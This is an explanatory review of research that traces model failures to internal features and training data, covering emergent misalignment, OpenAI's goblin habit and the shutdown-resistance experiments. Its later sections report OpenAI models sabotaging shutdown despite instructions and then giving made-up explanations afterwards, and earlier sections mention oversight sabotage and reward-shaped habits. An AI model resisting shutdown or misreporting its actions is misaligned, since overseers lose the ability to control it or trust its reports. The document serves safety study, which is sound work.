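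If the latent helped to produce the answer, replacing its activity with the average value should raise the loss. Testing this directly would take a separate run for each of about 2 million latents. The method estimates the result from the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activity changes. Along the latent's direction, that rate is g · d. Replacing the activity with its average moves it by −(a − ā) · d. Multiplying the rate by the size of the move gives the estimated change in loss:

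δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The score is large and positive when the latent is more active than usual and increasing its activation would make the answer more likely. The minus sign is needed because loss falls as probability rises.

As an invented example, suppose a latent's activity at some token is 5, which is 3 above its average of 2. The loss on the bad answer changes by −0.4 per unit of activity, so its score is −(−0.4) × 3 = 1.2. The loss on the good answer changes by +0.1 per unit, so its score is −0.1 × 3 = −0.3. The scores differ by 1.5, so returning the latent to its average should make the bad answer about 4.5 times (e^1.5) less likely relative to the good one.

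Dupre la Tour and Mossing average each latent's scores over all the tokens in the prompt, subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's, and average the differences over many pairs. The subtraction removes influences that favour both answers equally, as the comparison of two tokens did for Tan and colleagues. Averaging over pairs reduces the effect of any one prompt's wording. Scores can be averaged this way because the same latent can be identified in different prompts, whereas the tokens in a heatmap change with each prompt.

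The estimate assumes that the rate stays about the same over the whole move. If the rate changes along the way, the score can be far off, which is one reason to test the chosen latents by steering.

The pairing also limits what the score can explain. The model processes the prompt before it writes either answer, so the latent's activity on the prompt is the same for both, and only the gradients differ. Within these pairs, that activity is therefore not specific to bad answers. As with any sampled output, a high score can at most explain why the bad answer was likely.

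### Misalignment and undesirable validation

The first of their two studies used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and took the 100 latents with the largest average difference in score. The words most closely linked to these latents included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

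They then used each latent to steer the faulty model away from misalignment, and to steer a separate model that had shown no misaligned behaviour towards it. GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the latents changed the misalignment rate by more than random latents typically did. For comparison, the researchers tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the faulty model and the aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models in either direction, and their average effect was larger.

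The second study concerned a form of flattery in which a model validates a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. It used 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers. The latents selected by attribution were again more effective than those selected by difference in activity.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) independently support part of this result in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They repeated the model-diffing approach on four models with public weights and chose 126 latents for steering. Of these, 25 caused misalignment, but a latent's rank by change in activity did not predict how well it worked. In three of the models, latents chosen by their descriptions produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for latents drawn at random from those that had changed most.

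The same latent ranked first in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's rankings. It also had the strongest steering effect of all the latents tested for each fault, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since a relative increase from a score of zero would be meaningless. The latent is most active on emotionally charged political argument, and words linked to it include "screaming", "unacceptable" and "utterly". Answers steered with it were aggressive and often used violent or extreme language, so the researchers called it the "provocative" latent.

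### What the average can hide

Since there are about 2 million latents, the same one is unlikely to come first in two unrelated rankings by chance. But first place in an average doesn't show how many of the pairs a latent helps to explain. The following invented scores for 35 pairs show how coverage can differ from rank:

| Latent | Difference in score between bad and good answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
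| A | 3.5 in 10 pairs, 0 in 25 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 in all 35 pairs | 0.8 |
| C | 2 in 18 pairs, −2 in 17 | 0.06 |

Latent A ranks first, although it contributes nothing to 25 of the bad answers. Latent B contributes to every bad answer but ranks second. Latent C has a sizeable effect on every pair but would never reach the top 100, because its effect favours the bad answer about as often as the good one. Averaging can merge separate mechanisms here, as it did in the search for circuits.

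Reporting the score for each pair would largely solve this. If the provocative latent favoured the bad answer in all 35 pairs, and the pairs came from different, randomly chosen prompts, the 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions would be about 8%, or 2% with 148 pairs. Clustering the pairs by score might also separate subgroups, such as illegal suggestions and reckless medical advice. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report only which latents have the highest averages and how well those latents steer.

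Their choice of prompts also narrows the class of failures. The method needs both a good and a bad answer to each prompt, which excludes prompts to which the model always responds badly, although a developer would probably care about those most. The excluded failures might have the same causes in a stronger form, or different ones.

Wang and colleagues steered the models and graded new answers, so the steering results don't simply repeat the attribution scores. However, they used the same 44 prompts to rank the latents and to measure the effects of steering, and they don't mention testing on held-out prompts. As a check, they also ranked latents by their activity on the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent came 58th out of 2.1 million, so its selection didn't depend entirely on the evaluation prompts.

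### A general lever

Dupre la Tour and Mossing title their discussion of the shared latent "A 'provocative' feature causes both phenomena". The steering results show only that it *can* cause both, since steering adds activity at a strength the model might never reach by itself.

Vetter and colleagues found that how strongly a latent made an aligned model misbehave did not predict how well it corrected a misaligned one. In two of their four models, the latent that was best at causing misalignment did not consistently repair it across training topics. Steering can also create a more extreme fault than the one under investigation. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single jailbreak-persona latent produced a misalignment rate of 62%, while fine-tuning on bad advice never produced more than 35%.

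The provocative latent may also affect intensity, a quality that many bad answers share, since its associated words suggest intensity as much as malice. Turning it up might change a measured reply into an outburst when the user asks about ruling the world, and mild sympathy into emphatic agreement when the user expresses a grievance. A grader could then mark down both answers, even if the model's original flattery had a different cause. In that case the latent would affect how intense both answers are without explaining their content.

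The model trained to cheat on coding tests provides some evidence for this possibility. Wang and colleagues measured three of its faults: pretending to have used unavailable tools, removing safety oversight, and inventing facts about events it couldn't know. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent, which they had found through a different kind of failure, increased two of the three. But a latent that responds to descriptions of crimes increased sabotage of oversight the most, and a latent for deception was second best at increasing false claims about tools. A latent that affects several faults can thus exist alongside others that are more closely tied to a particular fault.

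One way to separate the two would be to steer with the provocative latent and grade the answers for faults with no obvious connection to tone, such as arithmetic errors. Another would be to lower the latent to its ordinary level in the flattering model and count how many undesirable replies to new prompts become appropriate. If most became calmer but still endorsed the user's false belief, the latent would explain their style but not the flattery.

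### Repairs on new prompts

Several 2026 studies tested related explanations on held-out prompts. The most direct test is in *BLOCK-EM*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026). They used the 44 prompts to choose 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again, penalizing any movement of these latents in the harmful direction, and measured the result on a separate set of prompts.

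After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of answers to the new prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also penalised the latents they had found with financial advice while training models on six other topics, including health, law and vulnerable code. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models gave the bad advice they had been trained on nearly as often as they did without the penalty, so it hadn't simply stopped them learning. Penalising random latents did not work nearly as well.

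This is strong evidence that a small set of latents matters for much of the class, including failures on topics that weren't used to find them. But misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under a strong penalty. In the relapsed model, the researchers found other latents in the same layer that could steer its behaviour. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The original 20 latents may therefore explain most failures after one pass through the training data but far fewer after several, when the same behaviour can arise through other latents.

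In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads instead of latents. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on different kinds of harmful advice. In each copy, they used 50 prompts to find the five heads that contributed most to a direction separating bad answers from good ones. Three of the five were the same in all the copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's five heads with those of the same heads in the original model, and tested the effect on 16 answers to each of nine other prompts.

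| Training topic | Misaligned answers before the repair | With the five chosen heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The repair reduced misaligned answers by about three quarters for financial advice and sports but by only 41% for medical advice, and repairing random heads produced part of that smaller drop. Coherence did not fall in any domain. Finding the same heads in every copy therefore did not mean that they explained the same share of the failures. The test repaired all five heads in each copy. For the three shared heads alone, Haseeb and Tahir measured only how strongly the model preferred prewritten bad answers, not what it wrote itself.

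Nadaf extracted a small group of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training, then removed them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. This more drastic repair reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the repair might have stopped bad behaviour from spreading or stopped the model from learning it in the first place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result is easier to interpret because their models did learn the narrow behaviour.

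### Whether emergent misalignment is one class

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that there is a common misalignment direction in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They calculated each fine-tuned model's direction as the average difference in activity between its misaligned and aligned answers. For versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on medical and financial advice, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it significantly more misaligned, while removing its own direction made it less misaligned.

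The format of the training data seems to account for part of this. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, with the content unchanged, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. They also found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training prompts averaged −0.73. For the advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain some of the pattern. Either way, how much of the class a proposed cause covers will depend on which prompts an investigator uses.

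Li and colleagues consider the distance pattern evidence against the persona account, because it doesn't appear when a model is prompted to act evil. This is a good argument against a complete switch to an evil persona, but a weaker one against the claim that persona latents contribute, since fine-tuning could raise those latents more on prompts that resemble the training data. The failure of one direction to transfer also doesn't rule out a shared set of latents. The 20 latents that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found with financial advice also reduced misalignment after training on vulnerable code. An average difference between good and bad answers may include their format and style, whereas those latents had to pass a steering test in both directions.

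Failures in the same class may also have different causes depending on the training method. Vetter and colleagues, Haseeb and Tahir, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu all fine-tuned their models with LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5, LoRA moves the model's activity towards a misaligned-persona direction, while full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, moves it away. Reducing activity along that direction would then be unlikely to fix bad behaviour that appears after full fine-tuning.

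## Goblins in ChatGPT and other failures traced to training

With emergent misalignment, researchers knew which training had caused the problem and searched the model for the internal parts involved. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company searched ChatGPT's training for the cause of an odd habit involving goblins, a search that didn't involve the model's internal activity.

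### From a few odd replies to a reward

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check after seeing each a few times. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Without the underlying rates, these figures don't show how common the words were. A rise of 175% could take a word from four replies in a million to eleven, or from 4% of replies to 11%.

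ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins became much more noticeable a few months later with GPT-5.4. An online post, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, quotes phrases such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI found its first real clue by counting such mentions across all of ChatGPT's replies. A token-level method could instead compare "goblins" with "disputes" in the quoted sentence and score how much each earlier word contributed to the choice.

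Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, which added a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful mentor and use playful language. According to OpenAI, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet trend.

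OpenAI then examined the model's reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

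Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the reason for higher scores, but answers with goblins may be more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again would show whether the reward favoured the word or the style around it. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences. If there were 21 datasets, 76.2% would mean the reward favoured goblin answers in 16 of them, and a reward with no preference would do so in at least 16 about once in 75 audits.

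### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins came in answers written without it. OpenAI tracked how often the two words appeared during training and found that their rates with and without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. It inferred from this that the habit had transferred, but some other part of the training that favoured whimsical language could also have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would separate these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

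The figures from ChatGPT's users are less parallel. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports how much mentions of goblins changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

Mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. The two sets of figures may be compatible, since one tracks a training run and the other compares two released models. But any transfer was very uneven in actual use, and it seems to have been strongest for the personalities most like Nerdy.

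*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of transfer in two small models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, using one fixed system prompt at a time, and then tested them under other prompts. One of the training prompts was close to the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The habit learned under that prompt hardly spread. The rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than under the other prompts.

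The result changed when the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt. These are averages over three specific prompts:

| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the specific prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

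Most of the 68.0% was already there after the first stage. The second stage added about 22 points on prompts not used in that stage's training, whereas the same training on a fresh model added almost nothing. A persona's habit may therefore spread mainly when the model already has some of that habit by default. This could apply to ChatGPT, where mentions of goblins had become more common months before GPT-5.4, but Zhao and colleagues trained their models on example answers rather than with rewards.

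OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop also helped to spread the goblins. The evidence is better for the earlier steps than for the later ones:

| Step in the loop | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to do this |
| Some rewarded answers contain creature words | The comparison of scores |
| The model uses these words more often in training | The rates tracked with and without the Nerdy prompt |
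| OpenAI fine-tunes models on such answers | A search found "many" examples with the words in GPT-5.5's data, but the post gives no count and doesn't say which model wrote them |
| The fine-tuning strengthens the habit | No direct test |

### Which words belong to the class

During the investigation, the failure class narrowed from overfamiliar replies to two words that a researcher had happened to notice. After searching the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI widened the class to a family of creatures including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but left out most uses of "frog" because they were legitimate.

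The stated reason for excluding frogs was how the model used the word, not whether the Nerdy reward favoured it, so the class does not seem to have been trimmed to fit the explanation. The failure is mentioning a creature when nothing in the conversation calls for one. Counting words measures this only roughly, since an answer about pond life should mention frogs. OpenAI later made roughly this distinction in an instruction to GPT-5.5. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

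The published numbers don't cover the wider class. The 66.7% figure is for "goblin" alone, and the reward comparison covers only "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI used those two words to identify the reward, so it could have used the other words as a held-out test. If the Nerdy reward also favoured "raccoon" and "pigeon", that would be good evidence of a common cause.

A test from outside OpenAI shows how easily an investigator can miss a class of failures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried a few short prompts on several GPT models just before OpenAI published its explanation. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. *Goblin Mode* took these results as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback had caused the habit. But a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor,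 and ten replies without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

The same post collects other people's guesses, including that human raters liked goblins and that programmers' talk of "cursed" code had spread into the model's vocabulary. A single reply about legal goblins would be consistent with either guess. The counts by personality and the comparison of rewards were much more informative.

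### GPT-5.5 without the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the words "goblin" and "gremlin" became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model's use of these words depended on the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI's fuller explanation can account for the habit in GPT-5.5, because training had begun before anyone identified the reward and the fine-tuning data contained creature words. But OpenAI published it after seeing the rise, and it doesn't predict how large the rise should have been. It also leaves open whether GPT-5.5 acquired the habit from the Nerdy reward during its own training or from answers that earlier models had written. Training one version with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered would show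 how much each contributed.

OpenAI has since made both changes, but its post gives no results for a model trained afterwards. Even a fall in creature words wouldn't be conclusive, since filtering them out of the data should make them rarer whatever caused them. A more informative test would be whether whimsical expressions that the filter doesn't cover also became less common.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI relied on the instruction not to mention creatures, which can hide the habit without removing its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a statement that the model-comparison site Arena ran GPT-5.5 without that instruction and also found the habit in its own traffic.

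### Tracing failures to blocks of training data

OpenAI could search its own rewards and training data, which outsiders can rarely do. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore worked with Tülu 3, a model whose training data was published by its developer, the research institute Ai2. Developers assemble such data from blocks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Murray and colleagues argue that models also learn accidental patterns in these blocks. For example, if most of the formally worded prompts come from a coding dataset, a model may respond to formal wording with code.

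Their first tool, SURF, looks for failures and needs no access to a model's internals or training data:

1. The investigator describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian".
3. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
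4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it. An attribute found in two prompts that scored 90 and 70 has a weight of 160.
5. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights. A search typically runs for up to 20 rounds.

Murray and colleagues ran about 15 searches for each model and failure, and kept 75 prompts. When the failure was contradicting a user who was right, 85% of these prompts produced a clear failure in Tülu 3, 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% in GPT-5.1 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. As with ProbeLLM, the search steers towards failures, so these aren't failure rates in ordinary use. But the failures were mostly repeatable. When the researchers reworded the top prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, the models usually still failed in tens of percent of the answers. Adding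 Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failure rates of its Claude models.

Some of these failures depend on wording in ways that are hard to explain. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In 20 repeats of each wording, it always rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear rule for which wordings fail, and they couldn't look for one in Haiku's training data because it isn't public.

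For Tülu 3, a second tool, TURF, traces failures to the training data. A language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every training answer, and the software sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups. Given a failure, TURF identifies the faulty feature of the answer and finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data. It then counts how often each group of prompt attributes appears with them. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

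When Tülu 3 gave unwanted code in response to an elaborately worded request, TURF identified formal vocabulary as the trigger. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. TURF found formal vocabulary accompanying 831 of 1,000 similar answers, a count that resembles coverage. The count doesn't measure specificity, because TURF doesn't correct for attributes that are common throughout the data.

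The researchers also tested a trigger by rewriting 1,500 logic questions in a layout that Tülu 3's training data uses for extracting facts from a text, often with a one-word answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The control model, Qwen2-7B, changed little. This is good evidence that the layout affects Tülu 3 in particular, although only retraining can show which examples taught it the association.

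### Changing the data

Murray and colleagues did retrain models for another failure. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replied that he hadn't invented it. A set of about 11,000 training examples teaches the model to challenge users' mistakes, and in about 250 of them the response rejects a false claim about an invention, such as James Watt inventing the airplane. The model seems to have learned to reject questions in this format, whether or not the claim was true.

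The researchers trained models with varying numbers of these 250 examples and of added examples that correctly answered questions about real inventions. Either removing the rejections or adding correct answers made the models less likely to reject true claims. Every version still rejected false claims over 90% of the time, so the changes largely preserved the behaviour the examples were meant to teach.

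A class-level explanation needs this kind of repair, but the 250 examples were only part of the cause. Removing the whole block of 11,000 lowered the background rate of wrong rejections further, so examples on other subjects had also contributed. Wrong rejections were also less common when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were ten examples of the assistant rejecting a claim.

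Tülu 3 had a harmless tic with a simpler cause. It often ended its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples follow this pattern, and 93% of the answers to problems with parts numbered 1 and 2 contain the phrase. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from the data, the retrained models never used it, and when they removed only some instances, the models used it less often. For this tic, the training data explains essentially the whole class of failures.

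The retrained models didn't go through Tülu 3's full reinforcement learning. In the original model, later training strengthened some accidental patterns and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which. Correcting the fine-tuning data might therefore have a different effect on a finished model. TURF also couldn't have found the Nerdy reward, because it searches examples rather than reward scores. At most it might have found the creature words in the data for GPT-5.5.

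### Training causes and internal causes

A training cause can explain why a habit exists and why it returns in a new model. A study of GPT-5.4's internals might have found a latent that became active before creature metaphors, and steering might have suppressed them. But OpenAI wouldn't have learned from it which reward to remove, or that the data for GPT-5.5 already contained the same creature words. A training cause can also connect failures that arise through different mechanisms, just as smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease.

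Every reply from a model has the same training behind it, whether or not it mentions a goblin. The Nerdy reward therefore can't by itself explain why some of a model's replies contain goblins and others don't. It helps explain differences only between models or stages of training, or in combination with a trigger such as the Nerdy prompt. Explaining why one reply under that prompt contained a goblin and another didn't would require examining the conversation and the model's internal activity, and the difference would be partly due to chance in sampling.

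Internal evidence can also show why similar training has different effects. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same goblin answers and changed only the system prompt. They then replaced activity in the fine-tuned models with activity from the original model. Where the habit had stayed with its training prompt, replacing activity at that prompt's tokens reduced it most. In a model where the habit had spread to other prompts, it fell most when they replaced activity at the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same under every prompt.

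They could also partly predict the spread before training. Across the goblin habit and three others, the more the model's internal activity under a prompt differed from that under the default prompt, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt (average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

This suggested penalising changes to the model's answers under the default prompt during training. When Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Under the training prompt, the rate rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. The penalty used only the default prompt, so most of the other prompts were a held-out test.

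## Explaining an agent's harmful act by its motive

Most of the failures discussed so far were single answers. An agent, a model that works on a task by taking many actions with software tools, can do harm over hundreds of steps, and nobody could trace every token behind those steps. Investigators therefore usually ask what the agent was trying to achieve. Reasoning models make this easier because they write out a chain of thought before they act. "Motive" here means the goal that an act serves in that written reasoning. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" describe what an agent wrote and did, not what it felt.

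A motive predicts when the act should stop, so investigators can test it much as they would any other cause. An agent that blocks its own shutdown to finish a task should have no reason to do so once the task is done, whereas finishing the task should make little difference to an agent that is trying to survive. In 2025, researchers disagreed about which of these motives explained one such case.

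### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that the computer they were running on would shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) report in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

They then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all OpenAI reasoning models, still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

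Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in July 2025 with Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. In their version of the test, the model requests maths problems one at a time and submits all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that requesting the next one will trigger a shutdown. A model that obeys therefore can't submit its answers.

The researchers began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran each version 1,000 times, and counted the model as compliant only if it went straight on to request the next problem.

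| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

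The idea for the third version came from Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task, or at least save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked for two incompatible things without saying which took priority. When the instructions specified the priority, the failures disappeared. The last two rows count against a strong drive to survive, because such a drive should have led to at least some resistance when the model faced replacement or had already finished its work.

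Rajamanoharan and Nanda also gave the new wording to o3 and o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs. This is a held-out test of the repair, since they had developed the wording on Gemini. The 95% upper bound on the rate of resistance is about 0.6%, but it applies only to repeats of this test. They say that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

### What the rewording changed

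The new wording ranked the instructions, but it also included an instruction to keep requesting problems. This was added because Gemini had sometimes stopped without taking any action, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict rule counted that as a failure. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from explaining how to comply rather than from ranking the instructions.

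The strict rule also made the failure class wider than Palisade's, which included only successful sabotage. A model that looked around the file system before complying had failed under the strict rule. This probably explains why Gemini complied in all of Palisade's runs with the instruction but in only 84% of Google DeepMind's. It also means that the reasoning behind the ambiguity account came partly from much milder failures than o3's. Nobody outside OpenAI could read o3's own chain of thought, because OpenAI doesn't release it.

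Gemini's reasoning contained another possible cause, the suspicion that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. This suspicion appeared in 33% of the failures without an advance warning and 89% of those with one, or roughly 140 of 160. The warning may have prevented most of the failures caused by conflicting instructions and left those involving suspicion of a trick. If so, the final wording may have worked partly by making the notice look less like a puzzle. Google DeepMind doesn't report how often the suspicion appeared when the model complied, so it's unknown whether it was specific to failures.

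### Clear instructions that some models disobeyed

Critics had suggested to Palisade that its instructions conflicted, so Schlatter and colleagues tried four clearer prompts. The strongest ended, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." These prompts reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown. The coding model codex-mini did so in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

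Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's prompts and confirmed that those prompts worked less well than the wording they had written themselves. They took this as further evidence that small changes in instructions have large effects. That may be right, but ambiguity can't fully explain why a model sabotages a shutdown when its instructions state which request takes priority.

A commenter on Palisade's post proposed a different explanation. Developers train reasoning models on tasks whose answers software can check, and the models may keep acting as if a hidden grader will score them at the end. On this view, the prompt needs to include a way for the model to still succeed, so the commenter wrote one that awarded points for allowing the shutdown.

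| Model | Google DeepMind's wording | The commenter's points wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied in all 1,000 runs | Not reported |
| o3 | No resistance in 500 runs | No resistance in 100 runs |
| o4-mini | No resistance in 500 runs | No resistance in 100 runs |
| codex-mini | Not reported | Resisted in 1 of 100 runs |

The ambiguity account therefore held up for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, at least with one wording. For codex-mini, Palisade's clearer instructions weren't enough, but the points wording nearly eliminated the failures. The commenter had refined that wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so only the o3 result comes from a model that wasn't used to refine it. The commenter had also clarified how to submit answers, after noticing that several models seemed confused about it.

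Both successful rewordings fit either explanation. Telling a model that the shutdown comes first resolves a conflict between instructions, but it also changes what counts as doing the task well. A researcher could test the two explanations separately by keeping the ranking of the instructions fixed and varying only whether the prompt mentions points or grading. If only the ranking mattered, resistance to shutdown should stay the same.

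The behaviour may extend beyond these models. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a write-up of a one-week replication project, says Palisade reported in September 2025 that several leading models sometimes bypassed a shutdown to complete a task. A fix that works for three models doesn't show what caused the behaviour in the others.

### Whether survival plays any part

Palisade also looked for signs of a survival motive. When the instruction to allow shutdown used the words "the machine" in place of "yourself", o3 resisted less, but the other models did not. When a warning added that the model would "never run again", every model tested resisted substantially more.

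This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that the models complied fully when it threatened to wipe and replace them. The results are compatible if the threat has an effect only when the instructions leave the model some room to decide. The commenter added a line much like Palisade's warning to the points wording. With that line, o4-mini resisted in 2 of 100 runs at normal reasoning effort and 2 of 100 at high effort, while o3 and codex-mini never resisted. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

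Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably recognised the dramatic warning as fiction. If so, a model might resist because a character in such a story would. The increase in resistance is therefore weak evidence that models try to survive when they believe a shutdown is real. People on both sides of the dispute later agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

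In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that a model which resists shutdown to finish its maths problems is already following the reasoning that worries safety researchers. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so in the reader's view a more capable model could reach the same conclusion about many tasks. The reader thought the rewording showed only that the models gave explicit instructions more weight than that reasoning. A reply said that instruction-following and a local judgement that this shutdown would interrupt this task were enough to explain the results.

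The two sides are partly explaining different classes of failure. One class is resistance to shutdown in this test, and the rewording removes nearly all of it in the models that Google DeepMind tried. The rewording dealt with only one obstacle, though, while the other class covers agents removing whatever stands between them and a goal. The reader guessed that the same instructions wouldn't stop a model from reporting its user to the government. An experiment could place several different obstacles in the way of one task, tell the model to leave one of them alone, and see what it does about the others.

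### The reasons models give

Schlatter and colleagues couldn't read the OpenAI models' chains of thought, so they asked the models afterwards to explain what they had done. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. But some reported following instructions to override the shutdown, when their instructions were the opposite.

OpenAI trains its models to give instructions from developers priority over instructions from users. The instruction to allow the shutdown was in the user's message, and models often said they had ignored it in favour of the higher-priority developer instructions. If that was the cause, moving the instruction into the developer's message should have reduced the sabotage, but the models then disabled the shutdown more often. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that the models had probably made up the explanation after the fact.

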